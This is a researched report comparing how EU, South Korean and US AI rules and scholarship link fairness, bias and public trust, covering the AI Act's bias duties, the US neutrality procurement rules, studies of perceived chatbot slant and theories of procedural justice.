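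Bias can also grow after a system goes into use. If the lender's model wrongly refuses many good payers in group B and is then retrained only on the loans it approved, its new data will include few good payers from that group, and it may go on refusing them. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate this risk, or reduce it as far as possible, in systems that keep learning. The rule does not apply to a model that stays fixed after its sale, although in the examination under Article 10, developers should pay special attention to outputs that influence later inputs.

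The Act has stricter requirements for accuracy than for fairness. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV requires this file to include the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" and the system's accuracy for specific groups, so the provider must measure discrimination in some way. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act names no fairness metric or threshold. The expert group's assessment list left the same choice to organisations, but under the Act they must record what they chose, and an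 authority can inspect the record. Someone refused a loan has no right to see the file, so even a well-documented test gives her no direct reason to trust the lender.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a provider needs to know each person's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other subjects. Sex and age are not on that list, so comparing error rates by sex or age is legally easier. The original Article 10 made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such prohibited data to detect and correct bias.

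The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Deployers of high-risk systems can now use it, as can providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from public services. On IPEX, a platform where European parliaments exchange documents, the summary of the Commission's proposal describes the wider exception as a way to make it easier to comply with data protection law.

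An organisation can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why it needed the sensitive data. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain "strictly necessary", and the final text uses those words. The text also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis.

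Article 4a does not require the organisations that the omnibus added to look for bias. Under Article 4a, for example, a retailer whose AI system decides which neighbourhoods get same-day delivery may check whether the system disadvantages an ethnic minority, but does not have to.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 mentions banks and insurers as examples, so the lender would have to do an assessment even though it is a private business.

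The lender would have to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It would also have to describe its human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

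Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the lender could write that applicants in group B will face more refusals, describe its complaints desk and start using the system. The list of required contents also does not include consulting the people affected, although the expert group had made their involvement part of fairness.

The AI Act keeps more of the procedural side of fairness. Besides the complaint arrangements, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The right covers most kinds of system listed in Annex III. A refused applicant could learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This is close to informational fairness, but the explanation would not tell her whether the system makes more mistakes about people like her.

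Article 77 lets equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, obtain documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work. Since the omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary and respond without undue delay. They can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

### When the duties apply

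The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The permission to process sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare. The Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

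If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The software company could release its scoring model in November 2027 and keep selling copies for years without meeting Article 10, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This deadline matters for public trust because people usually cannot switch to another provider when a welfare office or police force uses a biased system.

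The omnibus changed the timetable much more than the duties. Deployers can now reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, but the core of Article 10 did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its vote in June, emphasises that the law keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act regulates too much. People who worry about biased systems have the opposite reason to dislike the delay, because it will be another year before the AI Act requires the lender's supplier to examine its data. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime.

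### Standards on bias

The EU often sets general requirements for products in law and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements.

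Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing the standards for the AI Act. The work is late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

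Four documents bear most directly on fairness or trustworthiness:

| Document | Subject | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decision-making | Published 2021 | Sources of bias and ways to measure it |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Unwanted bias in classification and regression | Published 2024 | Techniques for reducing bias at each stage of a system's life |
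| prEN 18283 (JTC 21) | Managing bias in AI systems | In development | Concepts, measures and requirements |
| prEN 18229 (JTC 21) | AI trustworthiness framework | In development | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |

Neither of the two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sets a maximum gap between groups. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It describes several metrics, including equalised odds and demographic parity, without choosing between them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* lists it as a standard to consider for fairness. TS 12791 is more practical. It covers systems that sort cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", or predict a number, such as a credit score. It explains how to treat unwanted bias from the planning of a system through to its use,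 but the organisation decides how much bias is acceptable. Following either document does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because neither is a harmonised European standard.

The European drafts could have more legal weight. JTC 21 has put bias in a standard separate from its "trustworthiness framework", which covers record-keeping, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness. A company could therefore follow the framework without addressing bias, although the Act would still require it to do so.

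Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from the European network of equality bodies, asks whether standards will decide when a system is too biased. If the final bias standard set a number, such as the American four-fifths rule, a provider that met it could claim a presumption that it complied with the corresponding part of the AI Act. A court could still find that the system discriminated, because equality law applies separately. If the standard set only procedures, the provider could get the same presumption by choosing a metric, testing the system and recording the result. A number would be easier to check, but setting it would require a standards committee to make a political choice that the legislature avoided.

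### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law has "trust" in its title but contains less about fairness. The National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korean title uses *sinroe* (trust), but the provisions mostly use the related word *sinroeseong* (reliability or trustworthiness), which describes the system rather than people's attitude to it.

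The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening. A company that offers such a system must have plans for managing risks and for explaining results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records of what it did to make the system safe and reliable. This list does not mention bias or fairness, and it has no counterpart to the European duty to examine data for bias. Companies must "make efforts" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, which is weaker than the duty in Article 27 of the EU's Act.

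Parts of what the European expert group called fairness appear in the Korean Act under other names. The Act says that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result. It also lets the government issue ethical principles on safety and reliability, on access to AI for everyone, and on AI's contribution to human life and prosperity. Access was part of the expert group's fairness requirement, but the Korean list doesn't include equal treatment by the system. The EU's Act can leave discrimination largely to other laws, whereas South Korea had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law when it passed its Act.

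### Acceptable risk and trust

The EU's AI Act requires risk management to continue until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". For most Annex III systems, the provider makes that judgement itself. Outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. In the loan example, the software company would decide whether the remaining risk to group B was acceptable, without having to consult group B.

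In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Experts can judge a risk acceptable by comparing probabilities and benefits. Public trust in the system also depends on other things, such as people's experience of the institution that uses it. Laux and colleagues call the EU's idea of trust simplistic and accuse the EU of "overselling its regulatory ambition".

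They support this with a review of earlier research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector. From it, Laux and colleagues conclude that the Act's prospects of engineering citizens' trust are uncertain, and that the public's actual trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. People might distrust a welfare system that meets every requirement because they distrust the welfare office, or they might trust a biased system because it carries an official mark. (Researchers have tested in experiments whether certification labels have this effect.)

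According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the EU assumes that people will be reluctant to pay for services that use AI they do not trust, so it regulates the risks to increase trust and, through it, consumption and innovation. Laux and colleagues did not test this reasoning with their own data, and the Act was still a proposal when they first made their argument in 2022. The final version gives affected people somewhat more than the original proposal did, including the impact assessment and the right to an explanation, but neither gives them a say in whether a risk is acceptable.

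A defender of the Act can reply that law can only regulate what someone can check. An inspector can find out whether a company examined its data, kept its records and appointed someone to oversee the system, but cannot order citizens to trust it. A law that rewarded companies for raising trust would also encourage advertising as much as better systems. On this view, it is sensible to require trustworthiness and let trust follow if people think it is deserved. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, which suggests that the Act promises less than its critics suppose. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), an article on AI in health care, takes the more favourable view that the EU is trying to create an "epistemic environment of trust", roughly meaning conditions in which people can know enough to have good reasons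 for trusting a system.

The reply is a good defence of duties to test and document, but a weaker defence of the expectation that they will increase uptake. Uptake depends on what the public hears and believes about those duties. The reply also doesn't explain why the Act has no fairness metric, since error rates by group are as easy to check as overall accuracy if the company has the data. Lawmakers more likely left a metric out because they would have had to choose between conflicting ones and apply their choice to systems as different as credit scoring and policing.

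## The dispute in the United States over which bias undermines trust

The last two US administrations have both treated bias as a reason for people to distrust AI, but they define it differently. The Biden administration meant discrimination against groups such as racial minorities and disabled people, while the Trump administration means political slant that developers build into a system's answers. A system can have either fault without the other. A credit model might reject too many applicants from one group who would repay, without expressing any political opinion, and a chatbot might give every user the same partisan answer.

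### The case that discrimination is the problem

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was a voluntary guide to systems that can affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, including credit, jobs and housing. It defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of their race, sex, religion, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impacts, a lender whose model never used race could still discriminate if one racial group fared worse and the lender could not justify the gap.

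The Blueprint asks developers to assess equity during design, use representative data and guard against proxies, such as a postcode that indicates race. It also asks them to test for disparities before and after a system goes into use. Independent evaluators should report the results in plain language and publish them whenever possible. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, most such evidence goes to the authorities.

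The Blueprint bases these protections on civil rights and democratic values. A year later, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) connected them to trust. It called for holding developers and deployers to standards that prevent unlawful discrimination, and added, "Only then can Americans trust AI to advance civil rights". This claim is narrower than saying that fairness raises trust in general, since a person could rely on AI for medical information without expecting it to advance civil rights.

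In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, the think tank New America argued more broadly that people will not adopt AI without trust, and that trust depends on progress in making systems "safe, effective, and fair". It described this as common ground, because the Biden administration had built on foundations laid by the first Trump administration.

### The case that ideological slant is the problem

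President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His replacement order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in George Mason University, 2025).

In March, the new policy reached researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that studied the risks of advanced AI. Smith (2025) reports in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. Smith calls the change short-sighted.

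The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The text in the AGORA policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) from its risk framework. It also says the government should buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, as saying that systems must reflect "truth and objectivity" if all Americans are to adopt AI and benefit from it.

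The plan discusses distrust in a different passage, which lists it with complex regulation and a lack of clear standards as reasons sectors such as health care have been slow to adopt AI. In response, it proposes places to test AI tools and national standards for particular industries. The passage doesn't mention slant.

President Trump signed the order behind the procurement rule on the same day. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that Americans need reliable answers from AI because they will increasingly use it to learn and get information. It argues that ideologies built into models can distort those answers, and calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of them. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements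 of white people while producing them for people of other races.

The second example is a complaint about unequal treatment by race, and the order's definition of DEI includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex. Both administrations therefore object to openly treating people differently, but they disagree about unintended disadvantage. In its order, the Trump administration objects to incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into models, while NIST's framework says organisations should manage systemic bias. A senior official told reporters that DEI was the "main" target of the procurement rule, according to the government technology news site FedScoop.

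The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

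Under the exception in the second principle, a vendor can comply by disclosing its ideological judgements, for example by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. A model with an ideological slant could therefore pass if the vendor disclosed the slant, but would fail if the vendor hid it. The principle also bans only judgements that developers build in intentionally, whereas disparate impact does not depend on intent.

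The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicts that the order will have the opposite of its intended effect. It argues that agencies will withhold contracts from companies that don't meet the government's definition of neutrality, which will promote censorship and make AI less reliable and trustworthy.

### What agencies must put in contracts

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, gives instructions for carrying out the order. The memo repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so its neutrality principle, as written, applies to dogmas of any kind.

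Every new federal contract for a large language model must now require compliance with the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

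Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, the content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with other governments' rules, which could include the EU's AI Act. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the President's order the vendor must then pay for taking the model out of service.

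Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The memo also sets no passing score. It suggests testing models with pairs of politically oriented prompts, but each agency has to decide how large a difference between the answers is too large.

Despite its title, the memo does not explain how its principles will increase public trust. It cites no evidence on the subject and does not require agencies to publish what vendors tell them. Agencies decide whether to apply the principles to anything other than language models, so the memo does not automatically cover a statistical model that scores loan applications. A separate memo from April 2025 requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

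### NIST's revision and the September 2026 accord

In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan ordered NIST to revise its framework, NIST still described the revision as "in progress". The plan does not tell NIST to remove fairness from its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. However, the framework also warns that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes and says that responsible AI should be equitable. NIST may remove some of this language if it counts such words as references to DEI.

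In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The commitments reported in the press do not include fairness either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

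Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the signing, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. This is a third account of what trust requires, and it concerns reliability and safety more than either kind of bias. An auditor could still look for discrimination or slant, but the reported commitments don't require it.

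### Which discrimination laws still apply

None of these documents changes the laws against discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, and the order on "woke AI" requires agencies to follow applicable law when carrying it out. Title VII still covers decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. Other statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over, and none of these laws exempts decisions made by an algorithm.

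Federal enforcement has changed more than the statutes have. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion went further, challenging the EEOC's guidelines on constitutional grounds. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, because Congress wrote such claims into Title VII in 1991. In lending, it is disputed whether the statute covers unintended gaps. The lender in the loan example still cannot legally refuse applicants because of their race, but its 14-point gap in approval rates is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation.

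States have their own discrimination laws, and some have passed rules on AI. The White House has issued an order against state regulation of AI. In *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, GovWin IQ expected states to challenge the order in court.

### Whether slant affects trust

The most direct evidence for the second account comes from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies. They then showed people pairs of anonymised answers and asked about the answers' slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations.

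Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-largest, even though it advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

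The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolishing the death penalty and left out victims' families and deterrence. A Google model given the instruction presented strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states disagree. Harrison reports that people saw less slant in the neutral answers, thought them better and were more likely to trust them. The effect on interest in using the models was smaller. Westwood and colleagues found a modest rise among Republicans.

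This supports the claim that slant reduces trust somewhat, at least when people ask about politics. But because people also thought the neutral answers were better, it is hard to tell how much of the extra trust came from neutrality itself. Trust in one answer is also much narrower than public trust in AI. The study did not test discrimination, so it can't show which of the two biases reduces trust more.

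*Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* reports a 2026 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Some participants received a light or heavy warning that the chatbot was politically biased. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, 0.93 with the light warning and 0.86 with the heavy one, so the warnings removed about a quarter of the effect. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the heavy one.

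The warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to think that the chatbot favoured the other party. Persuasion, like the weight of advice, shows how far people let a system change their minds, although it is not the same as trust. The result suggests that politicians who accuse chatbots of bias could reduce people's reliance on them even when the accusation is false.

### Whether neutrality is easier to measure than group fairness

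Outsiders can test a chatbot's political neutrality more easily than a lending model's fairness to different ethnic groups. Anyone can send political questions to a public chatbot, but comparing error rates between groups requires loan records that only the lender has, and even the lender may not know its applicants' ethnicity. The results of neutrality tests are harder to interpret, though, because they depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions.

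Two critiques of earlier studies show how much ChatGPT's measured political bias depends on the test. One study asked the model for the average Democrat's and the average Republican's positions and compared them with the model's own. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that the model agreed with Republicans most of the time when the order of the two parties was reversed. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* criticizes another study for limiting answers to 30 words, and reports that the chatbot usually presented both sides under more realistic conditions.

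A single left-right score can also hide differences between topics. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring several dimensions. They found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A vendor that used such a model to check another model for slant could get a badly skewed result.

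Westwood and colleagues avoid some of these problems by letting people judge, but people have different ideas of where the centre is. Suppose the average Republican's centre is four points to the right of the average Democrat's. An answer halfway between them looks two points too far right to Democrats and two points too far left to Republicans. Its average rating is zero if the sample has equal numbers from each party, but 0.67 points to the left if the sample has twice as many Republicans. The finding that both parties saw a left-leaning slant is stronger evidence than an average rating because it holds whichever party's centre one uses, though it still doesn't show where a neutral answer would be.

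The two federal principles can also conflict. If most supporters of one party believe that unemployment rose last year when it fell, a truthful answer will look slanted to them. Hall acknowledges that people may regard a false answer as neutral and a true one as biased. He and his colleagues think this does not explain their results, since most of their questions concerned values. He also notes that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he writes that the administration's demand for unbiased AI did not yet come with guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

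Group fairness also requires a choice between metrics, since they conflict when base rates differ. But once a lender has chosen equalised odds, anyone with its records can calculate the same error rates. Testers who agree that a chatbot should be neutral can still get different results if they use different questions, answer lengths or samples of raters. The budget office's memo leaves these choices largely to vendors, so a company can report that its model treats paired prompts alike and omit that most users find it left-leaning.

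## Three views of how fairness and trust are related

Both sides of the American dispute assume that people will trust AI more once developers remove the right kind of bias. Scholars disagree. Some think treating people fairly is one of the main ways to earn their trust. Others think organisations owe people fairness whatever its effect on trust, and that trust is the wrong goal. A third group expects fairness to have little effect on trust, because people mostly trust systems that work well, benefit them and belong to institutions they already trust.

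A person can hold parts of more than one view, for example that a lender owes its applicants fairness and that fair lenders tend to gain trust. But the views lead to different advice. If fairness earns trust, a lender that wants trust should correct its model and tell people it has done so. If institutions matter more, a strong regulator might do more for trust than a fairer model.

### Fairness earns trust

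Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, explain how fairness could raise trust in an AI system. They start from the 1995 model, in which trust depends on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. They add predictability, which the management researchers Graham Dietz and Deanne Den Hartog had included in a later version of the model. They then identify four groups of technologies that could lead people to see these qualities in an AI system: fairness technologies, which detect or prevent discrimination; explainability technologies; auditability technologies, which let outsiders check or challenge a model; and safety technologies, which protect against attack.

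Accuracy and speed are evidence of ability, but they don't necessarily show benevolence or integrity. Most models are black boxes, so people can judge those two qualities only indirectly, through the company that builds or uses the model. Fairness technologies could give them more evidence. If a lender tests its model for discrimination and publishes the results, applicants can see whether it follows principles they accept, which is a sign of integrity.

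Toreini and colleagues link each group of technologies to ability, benevolence and integrity through a classification by the information-systems researcher Keng Siau. It divides the influences on trust in technology into humane qualities (roughly, how well the technology suits a person's character, experience and culture), environmental qualities (the task and the institutions involved) and technological qualities (performance, purpose and process). They rate the humane and environmental qualities as more important for fairness than the technological ones, and the technological qualities as most important for safety. The ratings are based on their own understanding, not a survey or an experiment, so the model explains how fairness might raise trust but isn't evidence that it does.

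Toreini and colleagues also describe a "chain of trust" from collecting data to using the finished system. A company can reduce bias early in the chain by cleaning its data, but the model implies that this affects users' trust only if they can see the improvement. They might see it in their own results, or more likely in news reports and long-term statistics. The choice of metric also matters, because the literature contains at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and experts could satisfy one that means nothing to the public.

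*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) also treats fairness as part of integrity. It cites an evaluation of a calorie-predicting system in which "fairness about bias" influenced trust scores more than anything else. The evaluation is only weak support, since the system does not make decisions such as who gets a loan or a job.

#### Procedural justice

Research on courts and police offers better evidence. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind studied why people accept decisions from authorities, including decisions that go against them. People who defer to an authority risk being exploited or excluded, and they usually can't check whether the outcome was right. For example, a defendant rarely knows what sentences similar defendants received. But she can see how the judge treated her, and she uses this to decide whether she can rely on the court.

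*A Relational Model of Authority in Groups* (Tyler and Lind, 1992) describes three things that people look for in an authority. The first is neutrality, which means basing decisions on facts and without prejudice. The second is good motives, which people infer from whether the authority listens and explains itself. The third is standing, which means being treated with the respect due to a full member of the group. An authority that does well on all three gives people reason to expect decent treatment in future cases, even if they lost this one.

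For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and reinterviewed 804 of them a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether the person had won. With two interviews, Tyler could take account of what people had thought before the encounter, which he couldn't have done with a single survey.

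Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested one part of the theory in an experiment. They gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, some could comment only afterwards, and some could not comment. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, still rated it fairer than those who could not comment.

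In lending, the theory suggests that procedural and informational fairness affect trust more than fairness metrics do. An applicant can't see error rates by group, but she can tell whether the lender gives reasons, lets her correct wrong data and offers an appeal to a person. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind (1998) found that fair procedures have a larger effect when people don't know whether an authority is trustworthy. Most people know little about the companies behind algorithms, so procedures might matter more for AI than for a familiar institution.

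One objection is that the theory is about human authorities. A judge who listens chooses to spend time on the defendant, who can take this as a sign of respect. An automated letter thanking an applicant for her patience costs the lender almost nothing, so she can't infer much respect from it. A defender of the theory can reply that the applicant is judging the lender rather than the letter, and that a lender shows it takes applicants seriously when it pays staff to hear appeals.

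Another objection is that fair treatment and trust may go together without one causing the other. In field experiments, training police to act fairly has not always made them seem fairer. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had officers follow a script based on procedural justice during random breath tests, and drivers' opinions of the police improved. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach with traffic police in Scotland, satisfaction fell compared with places where officers worked as usual.

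The experiment with the students also suggests a danger that an organisation could gain trust by holding hearings that change nothing, because people may think better of a procedure that lets them speak even when nobody can act on what they said. Procedural justice theory predicts when people will trust an authority, but it does not establish whether the authority deserves that trust.

#### The Federation of American Scientists' agenda

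*Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (2026) applies this view to policy. Published on 8 June by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, it introduces ten memos by outside experts, several of which propose visible procedures for fairness. Anna Lenhart proposes "Decision Subject Representatives", who would give people affected by high-stakes systems a formal role in governing them. Y. Tony Yang proposes community oversight and nurse-led audits of AI in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari want governments to use their purchasing to require fairness and transparency in AI, as the Trump administration does to require neutrality.

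Three days later, the Federation set out its reasoning in *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026). It argues that real harms explain the "crisis of public trust". It says trust will return only if institutions turn abstract commitments to fairness into purchasing rules, public engagement, safeguards for particular sectors and legal remedies.

The data behind the headline show that trust is low, but they don't show that fairness would raise it. The Federation cites surveys by the Pew Research Center and the public relations firm Edelman. In Pew's survey of June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That figure doesn't show why they were concerned, or whether guaranteed fairness would reassure them. Someone concerned mainly about losing her job to AI might not be reassured, because an unbiased system could still replace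 her. The wording of the claim also varies. The title in search results refers to guaranteed fairness, but the heading on the page refers to "policies ensuring fairness", which people might not believe will work.

Not all the harms that the agenda lists involve unfairness between groups. A widely used health care algorithm underestimated the needs of black patients, but Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that was wrong in 85% of its fraud determinations, and gunshot detectors have produced many false alerts. If people distrust AI because of cases like the last two, accuracy might matter more to them than equality. The Federation could reasonably answer that falsely accusing someone of fraud is unfair in the ordinary sense of the word, but this makes the headline less informative, because "fairness" then covers almost anything that could go wrong.

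### Fairness is owed whether or not it wins trust

A lender that refuses good payers because of their ethnicity wrongs them, even if all its customers trust it. On this view, arguing for fairness because it raises trust gives companies a wrong and unreliable reason to be fair. The lender would lose that reason to correct its model if a survey showed that customers didn't care how it treated that ethnic group, and it would have a reason to advertise instead if advertising raised trust more cheaply.

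The argument is particularly weak for small groups. Suppose the lender's model treats 5% of its customers unfairly, and their trust falls by two points on a seven-point scale while everyone else's stays the same. Average trust falls by only a tenth of a point. A company that tracked the average would hardly notice, although each person would be wronged as seriously as if the group were large.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues more generally against pursuing trust. She calls more trust "a stupid aim" and gives the example of investors who trusted too much and placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Organisations therefore have to be trustworthy first, and then give people evidence they can use to judge this.

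O'Neill is also sceptical of opinion polls. Someone asked whether they trust greengrocers could sensibly answer, "To do what?" She might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A poll on trust in AI hides the same distinctions. A customer may trust a bank's software to spot a stolen card, for example, but not to set their credit limit.

O'Neill's example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, so they have a reason to believe what it says about its socks. A lender could do something similar by promising to compensate applicants when an independent reviewer finds that it wrongly refused them a loan. Formal accountability can have the opposite effect by taking time away from the work itself. O'Neill tells of a midwife who said the paperwork took longer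 than delivering the baby. A developer could likewise lose time to writing a long technical file on bias.

O'Neill's argument does not by itself make fairness part of trustworthiness. She looks for competence, honesty and reliability, and a bank could have all three while openly charging one group more than another. Anyone who uses her argument to support fair AI has to add that organisations owe people fair treatment, a premise that comes from the ethics of discrimination.

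#### Whether anyone can trust AI

Other critics think nobody can trust AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, one person trusts another after predicting, usually from past behaviour, that the other will do as she hopes. The affective account adds that she expects the other to act out of goodwill toward her. On the normative account, she expects the other to do what he ought to, and can blame him if he fails. Ryan argues that AI can meet only the rational account, because it has no goodwill and cannot bear moral responsibility.

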